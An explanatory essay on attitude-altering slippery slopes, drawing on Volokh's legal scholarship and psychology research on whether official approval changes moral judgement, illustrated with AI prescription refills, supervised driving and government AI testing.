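# Attitude-altering slippery slopes: how official approval of one step affects acceptance of the next

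## The claim that approving one step changes minds about the next

In an attitude-altering slippery slope, adopting one measure makes a further measure more likely by changing what people believe is right, safe or legitimate. In January 2026, for example, Utah began letting an AI chatbot called Doctronic renew patients' prescriptions, with doctors reviewing every order at first. If officials later end that review because they take the state's permission as proof that the chatbot is reliable, the permission will have helped bring about a change it did not cover.

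The second half of that example is still only a possibility. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported in July that the company expects to move soon to fully automated refills. But the doctors' review was part of the programme's initial phase, so its end was probably planned from the start and would not be evidence that anybody had changed their mind. Showing the slope in Utah would require finding people who objected to unreviewed refills before January and came to accept them because the state had allowed reviewed ones.

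The American legal scholar Eugene Volokh named the claim and gave its fullest statement in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, a 2003 article in the *Harvard Law Review*. Step A is the measure an authority has already approved, which in Utah is refills that a doctor checks. Step B is a further measure that people might have resisted had it come up on its own, such as refills that no doctor checks.

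### Three links

The claim runs as a chain:

1. An authority approves A, and people conclude that A is sound.
2. They infer a reason for the approval.
3. They apply that reason to B, and so accept B more readily.

Approving one step doesn't force anyone to accept the next. Utah's officials allowed the chatbot under a "regulatory sandbox", a scheme that lets them waive laws for AI companies with promising technology. Such a waiver only permits a trial. A resident who concludes from it that the chatbot is safe is assuming too much, but does have some evidence, since the state let the programme proceed and a board of AI specialists oversees it. Volokh calls this way of thinking the is-ought heuristic. The waiver didn't reassure everyone. Perrone reports that eleven members of the state's medical licensing board wrote in March to ask for a halt.

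Several reasons can usually explain an approval, so it matters which one people infer. Utah's permission could mean that a chatbot may renew a prescription when a doctor checks the order or, more broadly, that software may do work the law has reserved for doctors. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania leaned towards the broader reading when he told Perrone that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human, "whether or not we want to call it that". The precedent worried Bressman, but someone who welcomed it could read it just as broadly.

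Only the broader principle covers B. A person who thinks Utah was right because doctors were checking can strongly approve of A and still oppose B as much as before. They may even oppose B more firmly, since it removes the checks that made A acceptable.

For this reason, a rise in support for A after an authority approves it is weak evidence of a slope. It shows at most that people concluded A was sound. Researchers in many fields have measured that effect many times, but they have seldom asked the same people about the next measure. Much of people's confidence in asserting or denying such slopes comes from confusing the effect of approval on support for A with its effect on support for the next measure.

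The effect should also shrink at each step in the chain. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of B's opponents conclude from the approval that A is sound, half of those infer the broad principle, and half of those apply it to B. An eighth of the opponents then change their minds. Volokh points out that a slope can work by changing the minds of only a minority, if that minority is large enough to swing the result. In an electorate split 55 to 45 against B, winning over an eighth of the opponents shifts nearly seven percentage points to B's side, and B passes.

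### Where the idea comes from

Volokh wanted to replace a metaphor with a list of mechanisms. He deliberately defines a slippery slope broadly, as any situation where decision A, which you might find appealing, materially raises the probability that others will bring about decision B, which you oppose. The person who worries about the slope may see the difference between A and B clearly and be in no danger of coming to accept B. Volokh therefore thinks we should ask whether other citizens, judges and legislators are likely to draw the line in the same place, rather than whether a line can be drawn at all. The line in Utah is sharp, since a doctor either looks at the order or doesn't, but on Volokh's account that doesn't guarantee the line will hold.

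He also describes a world in which slopes would be rare. Its voters are fully rational, have unlimited time for politics, and have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each voter has a favourite point on the scale of possible policies and likes other points less the further they are from it. In that world, an unpopular B would stay unpopular whether or not A passed. Attitude-altering slopes can arise because real voters lack the time and knowledge to work most questions out for themselves, and rely on existing law instead.

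Part of this claim is much older than 2003. Volokh borrows the phrase "the normative power of the actual", which describes how an existing arrangement comes to look like a proper one, from a 1933 article by the philosopher Morris Cohen, who credited it to the jurist Georg Jellinek. Volokh illustrates it with the American debate over internet surveillance after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court had ruled that police could, without a warrant, use a pen register, a device that records the numbers a person dials. After the attacks, Congress considered whether the government might track email addresses and web visits in a similar way. Supporters said this was the same as using a pen register. Opponents, including Volokh, said a list of web pages reveals far more than a list of phone numbers because it shows what a person has been reading about.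 Hardly anyone said the Court had been wrong about pen registers, although a ruling that the constitution permits a practice does not settle whether the practice is a good one.

The episode is consistent with the claim but does not prove it. Some of those who accepted pen registers in 2001 may have thought them reasonable all along, and others may have disliked them but seen no point in attacking a settled ruling during an urgent debate. Volokh writes that he would have liked to offer case studies, but that it is generally very hard to tell whether one legal change caused another or whether the second would have happened anyway.

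People usually make the slippery slope argument as a warning. James Madison, opposing a tax to support Christian ministers in 1785, told Virginians to "take alarm at the first experiment on our liberties". Charles Krauthammer, a columnist who favoured a total ban on guns, used the same sort of argument to support a first step. In the *Washington Post* in 1996, he called the ban on assault weapons purely symbolic as a measure against crime and wrote that its real justification was to "desensitize the public to the regulation of weapons" in preparation for confiscation. He argued that the larger steps would never come unless this one came first. *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, the version of the argument on Volokh's blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, remarks that here the claim comes from "someone who would welcome the slippage".

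Krauthammer's column makes it harder to dismiss the claim as a scare story spread by opponents of A. As an advocate of A, he had good reason not to mention a slope if he thought doing so would frighten off moderate supporters. But the column doesn't establish the claim, because advocates can overrate the effect of a first step as easily as opponents can, and Krauthammer offered a prediction with no measurements to support it.

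His word "desensitize" also leaves the mechanism unclear. Volokh asks why people would not accept A, then perhaps B, and stop when they reach the level of regulation they wanted all along. Voters with settled views would do that, but Volokh argues that many voters have no settled view and form one partly from the approval of A. He draws on expressive theories of law, which hold that a law can affect behaviour through the message people take from it, apart from its penalties. For example, a ban on smoking in public places may strengthen the custom of not smoking there even when the police rarely enforce it. In an attitude-altering slope, the law changes political behaviour, so that people support a proposal they would once have rejected.

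### Routes that need no change of belief

An authority's approval of A can lead to B without changing anyone's opinion of B. Volokh's main example is the fear that gun registration will lead to gun confiscation. Registration gives the government a list of houses to search, which makes confiscation cheaper. The list might also provide legal grounds for searches that the US constitution would otherwise forbid. If registration is enough of a nuisance, fewer people will buy guns, so fewer voters will resist confiscation. In the courts, approval of A can lead to B through binding precedent, which judges must follow even if they disagree with it. Political momentum is a borderline case, because a victory on registration may change legislators' beliefs about which side is winning without changing their beliefs about guns.

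Volokh lists six routes from gun registration to confiscation, including a change in attitudes, but he thought only two were fairly plausible, the lower cost of searching and the new legal grounds for it. So although he named the attitude-altering slope, he did not think it explained his own leading example. He allowed that it might be more plausible in other cases. He added that the first step can make the next less likely. Registration might rouse gun owners to organise, or might work so badly that supporters of gun control lose faith in it.

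The same mechanisms could operate in Utah. Once a chatbot is handling many refills, the company can save money by doing without the doctors who check its orders. A company with paying customers can also afford to lobby. Both can happen even if no official or patient comes to think better of the chatbot.

The distinction matters because each route calls for a different remedy. Volokh suggests countering momentum by passing A as part of a compromise that gives both sides something, so that neither looks like the winner. A constitutional limit can block B whichever way people arrive at it, and may therefore make A easier to accept. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June* notes that the Supreme Court has since held gun confiscation unconstitutional in *D.C. v. Heller* (2008), though by a narrow majority and perhaps not for every category of weapon. A voter who trusts that ruling has less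 reason to fear that a gun register will lead to confiscation.

The attitude-altering route is the only one that an authority could weaken by changing what people infer about the merits of what it approved. A regulator might announce that it allowed A solely because a human checks the results, or publish a list of what it did not examine. If people take such statements into account, they have less reason to extend the approval to B. The statements would not help against the other routes, because they would not make an unsupervised system more expensive to run or its maker's lobbyists less persistent.

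When B follows A in real life, all the routes may have contributed, and the sequence of events doesn't show which ones mattered. A survey experiment can isolate the effect of approval on attitudes. Researchers tell half of their respondents that the government has approved A, then ask everyone about B. The costs and the lobbies are the same for both groups, so any difference in the answers must come from what the approval led people to think.

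If people ignore a real slippery slope, they may end up with a B that most of them would have refused at the outset. They may also turn down a good A because they fear a slope that doesn't exist, a loss Volokh calls the slippery slope inefficiency. For example, someone who thinks supervised refills would help patients might still oppose them only for fear that they would lead to unsupervised ones.

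### Three kinds of official act

Volokh wrote about legislatures and courts. He thought much of his analysis might also apply to administrative and executive decisions, but he did not examine them closely. Those decisions currently matter most in AI, and three kinds of them could plausibly start the chain.

One form of official approval is regulatory sign-off, a formal decision that a product may be sold or used within stated limits. European Union member states may soon decide whether to approve Tesla's supervised driving system, possibly at a committee meeting on 15 December 2026, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026). Tesla now calls the system Assisted Driving, after previously calling it "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Here the first step, A, is a car that steers while the driver watches the road, and the next step, B, is a car that drives without anyone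 watching the road.

Another is government testing, in which a public body examines an AI model, often before its release and with or without the power to stop that release. Two such bodies matter most:

- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the government's main point of contact with industry for testing commercial AI systems.
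- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that studies advanced AI and tests ways of reducing its risks.

The American body recently changed its name. Giella (2026) recounts in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to say "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The centre is now listed on NIST's website as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

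Both bodies examine models before release by arrangement with the companies that make them. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes such agreements between CAISI and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI cannot legally compel a company to share a model and depends on goodwill. Such a test produces findings about a model but grants no permission. If members of the public mistake the test for permission, they are inferring an approval that neither body gave, before they have drawn any conclusion about the next step.

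The remaining kind of act is government use, in which a public agency adopts an AI system for its own work. The agency may choose a system because it is cheap or because a rival's contract has run out, but an onlooker may reasonably suppose that officials would not rely on something they thought unsafe. Use and testing can also reinforce each other. NIST reports that CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, to support the evaluation of AI at the point of purchase. A citizen who learns that an agency has bought a system can then take government scientists' help in evaluating it as a further sign that it is safe, without knowing which uses they had in mind.

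## Why people take a rule's existence as evidence that it is right

Volokh distinguishes the is-ought fallacy from the is-ought heuristic. The fallacy is to assume that a practice must be proper just because the law allows it. The heuristic, which he considers reasonable, is to treat the law as one piece of evidence that the practice is proper, which other evidence could outweigh.

Volokh illustrates the heuristic with peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus that is illegal in the United States. Suppose you ask someone who knows little about drugs whether peyote is dangerous. She may reason that Congress banned it, probably consulted experts first, and usually gets such things right, so peyote is probably dangerous. She could be wrong, because Congress may have ignored the experts or banned the plant for some other reason. But if the ban is all she has to go on, relying on it is better than guessing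 blindly.

She also has good reason not to find out more. Learning enough pharmacology to judge the question herself might take months, and her one vote would almost certainly not change the law. This is rational ignorance, which means staying uninformed because the knowledge is worth less to you than the effort of acquiring it. Volokh thinks it extends to many questions of fact. For instance, someone who knows nothing else about Turkey can reasonably treat its decades-long alliance with the United States as some evidence that it is friendly.

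He applies the same reasoning to moral questions. Few people have a worked-out philosophy of police searches, so they may defer to the Supreme Court if they think the Justices are usually right about such searches. The argument is weaker here because people have less reason to think the Justices reliable. Researchers can test whether a drug is dangerous, so a mistake by Congress may eventually come to light, but it is much harder to check whether the Justices are usually right about how much privacy a suspect deserves.

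Judges use existing law as evidence too. When American courts decide whether a punishment is cruel and unusual, they often look at how many legislatures still permit it. Volokh suggests that judges' reasons differ somewhat from voters'. A judge may think that an elected body has a better claim to settle the matter, even if she doesn't believe that legislators know more than she does.

According to The Volokh Conspiracy, this worry arises for people who already think A is wrong. If you think A is right, its effect on attitudes is no reason to oppose it, since you would be glad to see others accept it. Someone who thinks A is only slightly wrong may still fight it hard, for fear that public acceptance of A will lead to several worse measures.

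### How much an approval should change a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change that the heuristic justifies. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person thinks a measure is as likely to be sound as unsound, so that she puts the probability that it is sound at 0.5. Suppose also that the authority approves 80% of sound measures and 30% of unsound ones. Once the authority approves this measure, the probability that it is sound becomes:

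P(sound | approved) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

Of 100 proposals, 50 are sound and 50 are not. The authority approves 40 of the sound ones and 15 of the unsound ones, so 40 of the 55 approved proposals, or about 73%, are sound.

How much she learns from an approval depends on how much more often the authority approves sound measures than unsound ones. If it approves everything, approved measures are no more likely to be sound than proposed ones, so her estimate should stay at 0.5. The table gives the results for other assumptions.

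| Belief before approval | Share of sound measures approved | Share of unsound measures approved | Belief after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 30% | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 60% | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 30% | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 30% | 0.96 |

A person who assumes that the authority never approves an unsound measure will be certain that whatever it approves is sound, which is the is-ought fallacy in numerical form. But people can also go wrong while using the heuristic correctly, if they overrate the authority's ability to tell sound measures from unsound ones. If the authority actually approves 60% of unsound measures, its approval justifies only a 0.57 probability that a measure is sound. Someone who thinks it approves only 30% of them will arrive at 0.73 without any error of logic.

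People can overrate an authority by misunderstanding which question it answered, as they may have done with the ruling on pen registers. A court that considers only what the constitution permits might uphold 90% of wise surveillance powers and 80% of unwise ones. Its approval of a power should then raise someone's belief that the power is wise from 0.5 to only 0.53. A product can also be legal because no authority has examined it, in which case its legality is no evidence that it is safe.

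A legislature may judge better than a citizen partly because it has many members. Volokh cites a paper by Dhammika Dharmapala and Richard McAdams that applies the Condorcet jury theorem to legislation. According to the theorem, if each member of a group is slightly more likely than not to be right, and all of them judge independently, a majority vote is more reliable than any one member. With 101 legislators who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. This advantage depends on independence, so if the legislators all vote as one of two party leaders instructs, their votes may reflect only the leaders' judgement.

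Volokh also cites a survey suggesting that people respond to enactment. Paul Sniderman and Thomas Piazza found that 43% of respondents supported racial preferences in federal contracting, but 57% did so after hearing that Congress had enacted them. The increase is equivalent to persuading about a quarter of those who would not otherwise have supported the policy. Like most of the experiments on whether legality changes moral judgement, the survey measured support for A alone. It also does not show why support rose. Respondents may have reasoned as the peyote example suggests, but Sniderman and Piazza attributed the increase to the law's appeal as a "persuasive symbol", which need not involve any reasoning about how well Congress judges.

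### Wanting the rule to be right

People may also think well of a rule because they want to believe the rules they live under are good. Volokh quotes the historian James Bryce, who wrote that a conscientious citizen "naturally prefers to think that which he obeys to be right". Volokh suggests that the heuristic may be stronger because most people want to see the legal system as basically fair.

Psychologists have studied this wish as system justification, the motive to see one's social system as fair and legitimate. In *Inequality, discrimination, and the power of the status quo*, Kay, Gaucher and colleagues (2009) argued that this motive leads people to see the way things are as the way they should be, a process they called injunctification. As Day and Fiske (2017) summarise one of the results, the motive made people more inclined to think that there should be many rich politicians.

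Friesen, one of Kay's co-authors, tested whether the motive could also work in favour of equality. In *Women and (dis)interest in government* (2009), he strengthened the motive in some of 64 female undergraduates, then gave all of them information suggesting that there were either many or few women in federal politics. The women with the stronger motive who read that there were many expressed more egalitarian attitudes than the rest. In a second experiment, with 90 women, those with the stronger motive who read that there would soon be many women in politics reported more interest in politics themselves.

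Information alone can't easily explain the first result. Everyone who read that there were many women in politics had the same evidence about what women can do there, but those with a stronger motive to think well of the system gave more egalitarian answers. The motive also seems to have no fixed political direction, since it can lead people to favor whatever arrangement they believe they live under. An authority that approves A changes that arrangement, so people who want to think well of the system would then have a reason to think well of A, however poor the authority's record. But the study divided 64 women among four conditions, or about 16 in each, and in groups that small a few unusual answers can create or hide a difference.

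Other experiments in the same line of research suggest that people justify an arrangement more when they expect it to last. In *Perceptions of Inevitability and the Motivated Rationalization of Social Inequality*, Laurin (2008) had 43 Canadians read a forecast of the share of top business executives who would be women in 2010. Some read that the share would hardly change from its 2001 level, and others that it would rise by about 22 percentage points or fall by 7. They then said how much they would support six community programmes for disadvantaged groups, none of which concerned women in business. Laurin counted low support as a sign of justifying the system, because backing such a programme means admitting that something needs correcting. She reports that people justified the system more when change seemed unlikely.

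Laurin's result, like Friesen's, suggests a motive at work, because a forecast about women executives is not evidence about whether an unrelated programme for the disadvantaged is worthwhile. In *Restricted Emigration, System Inescapability, and Defense of the Status Quo*, Laurin, Shepherd and Kay (2010) similarly found that people who read that their country was difficult to leave defended it more strongly, even on matters unrelated to emigration, such as relations between men and women. The samples were again small. One of the experiments had 28 participants, all Canadian women, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Who Cannot Escape a System*.

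If these findings hold, a permanent approval should improve people's opinion of A more than a trial does. Utah's waiver for the prescription chatbot would then affect attitudes less than a permanent change in the law, even if the same officials had examined the same evidence for both. This is an extrapolation, because people in these experiments defended a country's institutions in general, and nobody asked them about a newly approved product.

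A much larger study found no support for a related prediction of the theory. Some supporters of system justification theory expect greater inequality to make people keener to defend the system, because it conflicts more with their wish to believe the system is fair. Trump and White (2018), in *Does Inequality Beget Inequality?*, tested this on a nationally representative sample of 1,020 Americans. Everyone saw an accurate graph of the rise in US income inequality, but for half of them the researchers cut off the bottom of the scale so that the rise looked steep. As intended, more of those who saw the steep line agreed that inequality had increased dramatically (66%, against 40% of the others).

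Their opinion of the system did not improve. On a scale from 0 to 1, those who saw the steep line rated the fairness of American society 0.03 lower, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Trust in institutions and approval of the economic system did not change significantly. Two smaller studies also found no improvement. Trump and White stress that they did not test whether the motive exists, and their result doesn't contradict Kay's. But it weakens the idea that people defend an arrangement more strongly simply because they have learned more about how unfair it is. For slippery slopes, this implies that an approval people see as plainly unjust may not produce the acceptance the theory predicts.

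### Judging what exists as good

People can think well of existing arrangements without having a motive to do so. In 2009, Scott Eidelman, Christian Crandall and Jennifer Pattershall described an existence bias, the tendency to treat the mere fact that something exists as a sign that it is good. Someone who learns that a town's buses are free might think better of free buses than someone who hears the same scheme described as a proposal. The person need not trust the town council or want to believe that the town is fair.

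*Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (*Social Influence*, 2016) argues that the bias depends on how strongly a person resists change. Its evidence includes a reanalysis of earlier data on longevity bias, the related tendency to favour what has existed for a long time. The Americans who favoured a long-standing practice were those who identified more strongly as Republicans, whom the researchers expected to resist change more. This matters for the slope because A is usually new. People who dislike change may at first prefer the old arrangement and accept A only once it has become familiar.

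Experiments with invented groups help show how people can come to approve of something because it exists. In work described by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), children and adults heard about disparities between these groups. For example, the Blarks had more money than the Orps. Both children and adults tended to explain the gaps by something inherent in the groups rather than by history or circumstance, and those who did were more likely to think the gap fair. They are unlikely to have been protecting their faith in their own society, since they did not belong to the invented one. When the researchers gave children an explanation based on circumstances, far fewer of them thought the gap fair.

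The same habit could lead people to assume that an authority approved A on its merits, unless somebody tells them about the lobbying or the deadline behind the approval. This explanation doesn't require people to have a motive to justify the system, and critics have questioned more generally whether such a motive is necessary. Rubin, Owuamalam and colleagues (2023), in *A social identity model of system attitudes (SIMSA)*, offer several explanations of why disadvantaged people support the systems they live under, none of which depends on a separate motive of this kind.

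The disagreement matters to regulators. If people rely on an approval because they think the regulator judges well, it can correct them by publishing how often it makes mistakes or what it did not examine. This would have less effect on people who want to believe that the system works, or who respond only to the fact that A is now in use.

### When the effect should be strongest

Volokh offers four conjectures about when attitude-altering slippery slopes are most likely and calls them "unproven, but I think plausible". All four rest on the premise that people use the law to fill gaps in their own knowledge.

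He expects such slopes where many people, or at least a swing group, do not already feel strongly. The arithmetic supports this: with approval rates of 80% and 30%, approval moves a person who starts at 0.5 by 23 percentage points, but moves someone who starts at 0.1 by only 13 and someone who starts at 0.9 by only 6. In the case of AI, the condition seems more likely to hold for narrow questions than for broad ones. A person may have firm feelings about AI in general, especially if it threatens her job, and still have no view on whether software should renew a blood-pressure prescription without a doctor's check, so an official decision on that question has more room to influence her.

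Volokh also expects stronger effects where voters are pragmatists rather than ideologues. He suggests that devout Marxists and Christian fundamentalists have less need of the government's opinion because they have belief systems meant to answer most questions. Followers of Edmund Burke, by contrast, have more use for it. Burke, an eighteenth-century statesman, thought each person's own stock of reason was small and advised drawing on "the general bank and capital of nations". This condition probably holds in part for AI. The older ideologies have no ready answer to how much of a car's driving a computer should do, so even committed ideologues have to weigh the pros and cons. But other uses of AI do touch settled principles. Someone who believes that a machine must never decide to kill a person will not change her mind because a defence ministry has approved a weapon that does so.

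AI most clearly fits Volokh's conjecture that people defer more on complex subjects, because few people outside the field can tell from using a system how often it will fail in rare cases. Volokh also says that replacing a simple rule with a complicated one can make later slippery slopes more likely. Anyone can understand and defend the rule "Only a doctor may renew a prescription." Once the rule is that software may renew certain drugs under certain checks, most people will feel less able to judge whether a particular check is still needed.

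But complexity also makes the authority's job harder. If officials cannot reliably find the faults in an AI system, they will approve more unsound ones, and their approval will be weaker evidence. People might then defer most on the subjects where deference is least justified. In the table's terms, they would move to 0.73 when the facts support only 0.57.

The remaining condition is that the public generally trusts the authority. It is harder to tell whether AI meets this condition without survey data on whom people trust to regulate it. Volokh notes that the more people see laws as deals for special interests, the less those laws will alter attitudes. Someone who sees the voluntary testing agreements between governments and AI companies as such a deal will discount the results. The testing bodies are also new, so the public has little evidence of how often they miss faults. People may instead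 judge them by the reputation of an older regulator, such as the one that approves their medicines, and so give an AI test more weight than its own record could justify.

If people's wish to believe in the system also matters, then so do conditions that Volokh did not list. Friesen, Laurin and colleagues (2018) name threat, dependence on the system and the inability to escape it as conditions likely to make people defend the status quo. AI could seem inescapable even without official approval. A person who believes that AI will spread whatever anyone decides may start to think better of it for that reason alone, and researchers who survey people after an approval could easily attribute the change to the regulator.

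## Whether legal status changes moral judgement

Researchers can test whether people treat a law as evidence of right and wrong by describing the same act to everyone and changing only whether it is legal. *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports four experiments of this kind, which Mane Kara-Yakoubian, Jonathan Fugelsang and Alexander Walker ran with 1,053 people in Canada.

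Participants read ten short scenarios set in invented countries, about acts such as burning a national flag, hunting deer or abandoning a shopping cart. Each scenario described the act as either illegal or "not illegal", and participants rated it from 1 (not at all wrong) to 7 (very wrong). In all four experiments, they rated an act as more wrong when it was illegal, and they thought less of the person who did it. Kara-Yakoubian gives the direction of these differences but not their size. A preprint from the same project, *Between Law and Conscience*, reports the same pattern in three experiments with 1,226 participants.

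The second experiment tested whether people condemn the illegal version only because they dislike deliberate lawbreaking, by including people who had broken the law by accident. Participants judged deliberate lawbreakers most harshly, but they still judged accidental ones more harshly than people who had done the same thing legally.

Participants may have taken the ban as a sign that the act was harmful, as in the peyote example, or they may have thought the act wrong simply because it was illegal. Burke and Sommers (2022), in *Reducing Prejudice Through Law*, quote the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro, who thinks that nearly everyone considers theft wrong but only some people consider it wrong partly because it is illegal. When a ban ends, people who took it as a sign of harm should think the act less harmful than before. People who objected only to lawbreaking lose that objection, but they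 learn nothing about the act itself and so have no new reason to accept a further step.

In the third experiment, the effect appeared whether the laws came from an elected government or from a totalitarian one in which citizens had no say. This is surprising if people defer to laws because they think lawmakers judge well. The effect could still have been weaker for the dictator's laws, or participants may have assumed that even dictators mostly ban harmful things. But *Between Law and Conscience* describes legality as a heuristic cue, a simple sign that people use as a shortcut, and such a cue could influence people even when they have little reason to trust its source.

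In three of the four experiments, legality made more difference to people who saw respect for authority as a moral virtue. In the fourth experiment, some of the 321 participants read that local residents found the act acceptable, some read that residents found it unacceptable, and the rest read nothing about local opinion. Legality made the most difference when residents' views matched the law. When they conflicted, legality had no significant effect, though each condition had so few people that the experiment could have missed a small one. Official approval may therefore do little to make an act more acceptable if most people openly dislike it.

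Earlier studies gave mixed results. Bilz and Nadler (2008), in *Law, Psychology & Morality*, describe a survey that Walker and Argyle conducted a few months after Britain decriminalised attempted suicide. People who thought it was now legal were no more tolerant of it than people who thought it was still a crime. Walker and Argyle then labelled acts such as littering as criminal or not, and again found no effect. In 1967, Berkowitz and Walker asked participants to rate various acts twice. Between ratings, they told some participants whether each act was now legal, and told others that over 80% of their peers strongly agreed or disagreed that it was immoral. Being told the law moved participants' ratings towards it, but being told their peers' opinions had a larger effect.

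Bilz and Nadler put little weight on the null results because the samples were small. They also doubt the positive result, because participants may have given the answers they thought the experimenter wanted. An experiment by Barron and Hebl, which Burke and Sommers summarise, largely avoids this problem by measuring how people spoke, since fluency is hard to fake. Its 229 participants interviewed a gay or lesbian job applicant after learning that their area either did or did not ban discrimination based on sexual orientation. Those who thought a ban was in force held longer interviews, used fewer anxious words and stumbled less. But they may have taken more care to avoid breaking the law, in which case their moral views need not have changed.

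### Permitted and approved

Most of these experiments compare "illegal" with "not illegal", so we can learn little from them about official approval. Most people probably assume that abandoning a shopping cart is legal until they hear otherwise, so they learn almost nothing from the words "not illegal". The whole difference between the groups could come from the word "illegal" making the act look worse. A regulator's approval also means that an authority looked at the product and accepted it.

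To separate the two effects, researchers need a comparison group that has heard nothing about the law. *Law and moral order* tested whether an indictment, a conviction, an exoneration or a dropped case changes people's view of questionable behaviour, and two of its four studies included such a group. Even an exoneration is an imperfect stand-in for approval, though, because it clears a person without necessarily endorsing what they did.

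*The influence of the legislative and judicial branches on moral judgment* (2022) comes closer to testing the effect of approval. Participants rated ethically dubious acts that a legislature or a court had permitted or prohibited. They thought an act more moral when the legislature permitted it, and courts had a similar influence. The effect worked through participants' sense of what other people accept, and it weakened when the two branches disagreed. If disagreement between other official bodies works the same way, Utah's permission for the prescription chatbot may have become less persuasive when members of the state's medical licensing board wrote a letter asking for a halt. But this experiment also compared permission with prohibition, so it doesn't show how much permission increases acceptance of a product that no law had forbidden.

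### Reading the news of a ruling

People are more likely to read about a court decision than to see an act labelled legal or illegal. Chen and Yeh (2025), in *Shaping societal norms*, imitated this by paying online data-entry workers ten cents a paragraph to type out text. The workers first typed three unrelated paragraphs in Filipino, then one assigned at random. Some typed a news report of a conservative American obscenity ruling, such as one that let North Carolina ban the sale of hardcore pornography in bookstores. Others typed a report of a progressive ruling, such as one that let a gay pornography website keep filming in a house in Miami. A control group typed a paragraph about jazz. Everyone then answered questions about subjects such as divorce, premarital sex and pornography laws.

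Workers who typed a progressive ruling gave more liberal answers about sex and changed their view of what other people do or accept, but they did not report different sexual behaviour of their own. Typing a paragraph can't change how many partners somebody had last year, so a rise in the number reported would have suggested that the workers had only become more willing to talk about sex. The absence of a rise makes greater candour a less likely explanation for the shift in attitudes.

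But the reports differed in more than who won. The Miami report describes men who live together and have sex on camera, while the North Carolina one is mostly about the limits of free speech. Reading about the Miami house might affect someone's answers about sex whatever the judge decided. A cleaner test uses the same case and changes only the outcome.

Shortly before the US Supreme Court ruled on same-sex marriage in June 2015, Tankard and Paluck ran an experiment, which they reported in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017). They recruited more than 1,600 people, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. Some read an article predicting a ruling in favour of same-sex marriage, and others read a version predicting a ruling against it. Those who expected a favourable ruling were more supportive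 of same-sex marriage and thought that other Americans were more supportive as well.

Burke and Sommers also kept the subject constant, leading participants to believe that American law either allows or forbids employers to discriminate against people with clinical depression. On average, those who thought it forbidden expressed less prejudice against people with depression. But the difference appeared only among participants who saw the law as morally authoritative, and they got substantially the same result when they repeated the experiment. This fits Volokh's conjecture that the effect depends on trust in the authority. It is harder to reconcile with Kara-Yakoubian's finding that totalitarian laws influenced people despite having no democratic backing. The results may differ because people had no stake in the laws of an invented country, whereas many Americans already had opinions about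 their own courts.

### When the law follows opinion

Legal changes outside the laboratory are harder to interpret because laws often follow opinion. Bilz and Nadler give the example of laws that require people to clean up after their dogs. People may think they ought to clean up because the law requires it, or cities may have passed the laws because most people already thought they should. If support was already rising, it will keep rising after the law passes even if the law has no effect.

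*Perceived psychosocial impacts of legalized same-sex marriage*, a review of research on sexual minority adults, sets out four possible outcomes that Flores and Barclay proposed:

- Legitimacy: opinion moves towards the law.
- Backlash: opinion moves away from it.
- Polarisation: supporters and opponents move further apart.
- Consensus: the law reflects opinion and does not change it.

The review found that research on same-sex marriage generally suggests that legalisation confers legitimacy. The largest American study, by Ofosu, Hehman and colleagues (2019), used about a million responses to online tests of anti-gay bias, collected over 12 years. According to the McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S.*, bias was already falling or stable in states that legalised same-sex marriage at the state level, and it fell about twice as fast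 after legalisation.

Because states legalised at different times between 2004 and 2015, the researchers could compare each state's trend before and after its own change. A steady national decline in bias would not change pace at a different date in each state. But, as Burke and Sommers point out, the design can't rule out that a surge of tolerance within a state led to the law and continued after it. Hehman, the senior author, also accepts that laws and attitudes may influence each other.

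Fifteen states had not legalised same-sex marriage when the Supreme Court's ruling required them to, and anti-gay bias there increased immediately afterwards. Growing local support usually confounds such comparisons, but it can't easily explain a change imposed by a national court. Opinion therefore moved away from the law where the confound was weakest. The faster decline in bias elsewhere could still be real. The fifteen states probably had more opponents to begin with, and some residents may have resented the way the change came about. Hehman suggests that support in the fifteen states had not reached the point at which a majority would accept the ruling.

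Washington State voters legalised cannabis for adults by ballot measure in 2012, with about 56% in favour. The Public Health Institute's *Support for Marijuana Legalization Grew in Washington State Since Vote Passed* (2016) reports that 14% of those who voted no would now change their vote, compared with 4.8% of those who voted yes. Applied to the original result, these changes would add about 6.2 percentage points to the yes side and remove about 2.7, a net gain of 3.5.

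The survey had no comparison group in another state, and support for legal cannabis was rising across the country at the time. Meenakshi Subbaraman, its lead author, also suggests another possible explanation, that the problems opponents feared had not appeared. In that case, voters would have learned from the results of legalisation rather than deferring to the state's approval. Officials often hope for this when they approve a trial. Such learning is less likely than deference to mislead people, because it depends on how the policy turned out.

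NORML's *Adult-Use Legalization Doesn't Influence Children's Attitudes Toward Cannabis* (2022) describes research from Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard Medical School that followed early adolescents for three years and compared those in states with and without legal cannabis. State law had no significant overall effect on how risky they thought the drug was. NORML campaigns for legalisation, so it has an interest in publicising this result. The result is also weak evidence about adults, because children may not know what their state allows or take much interest in it.

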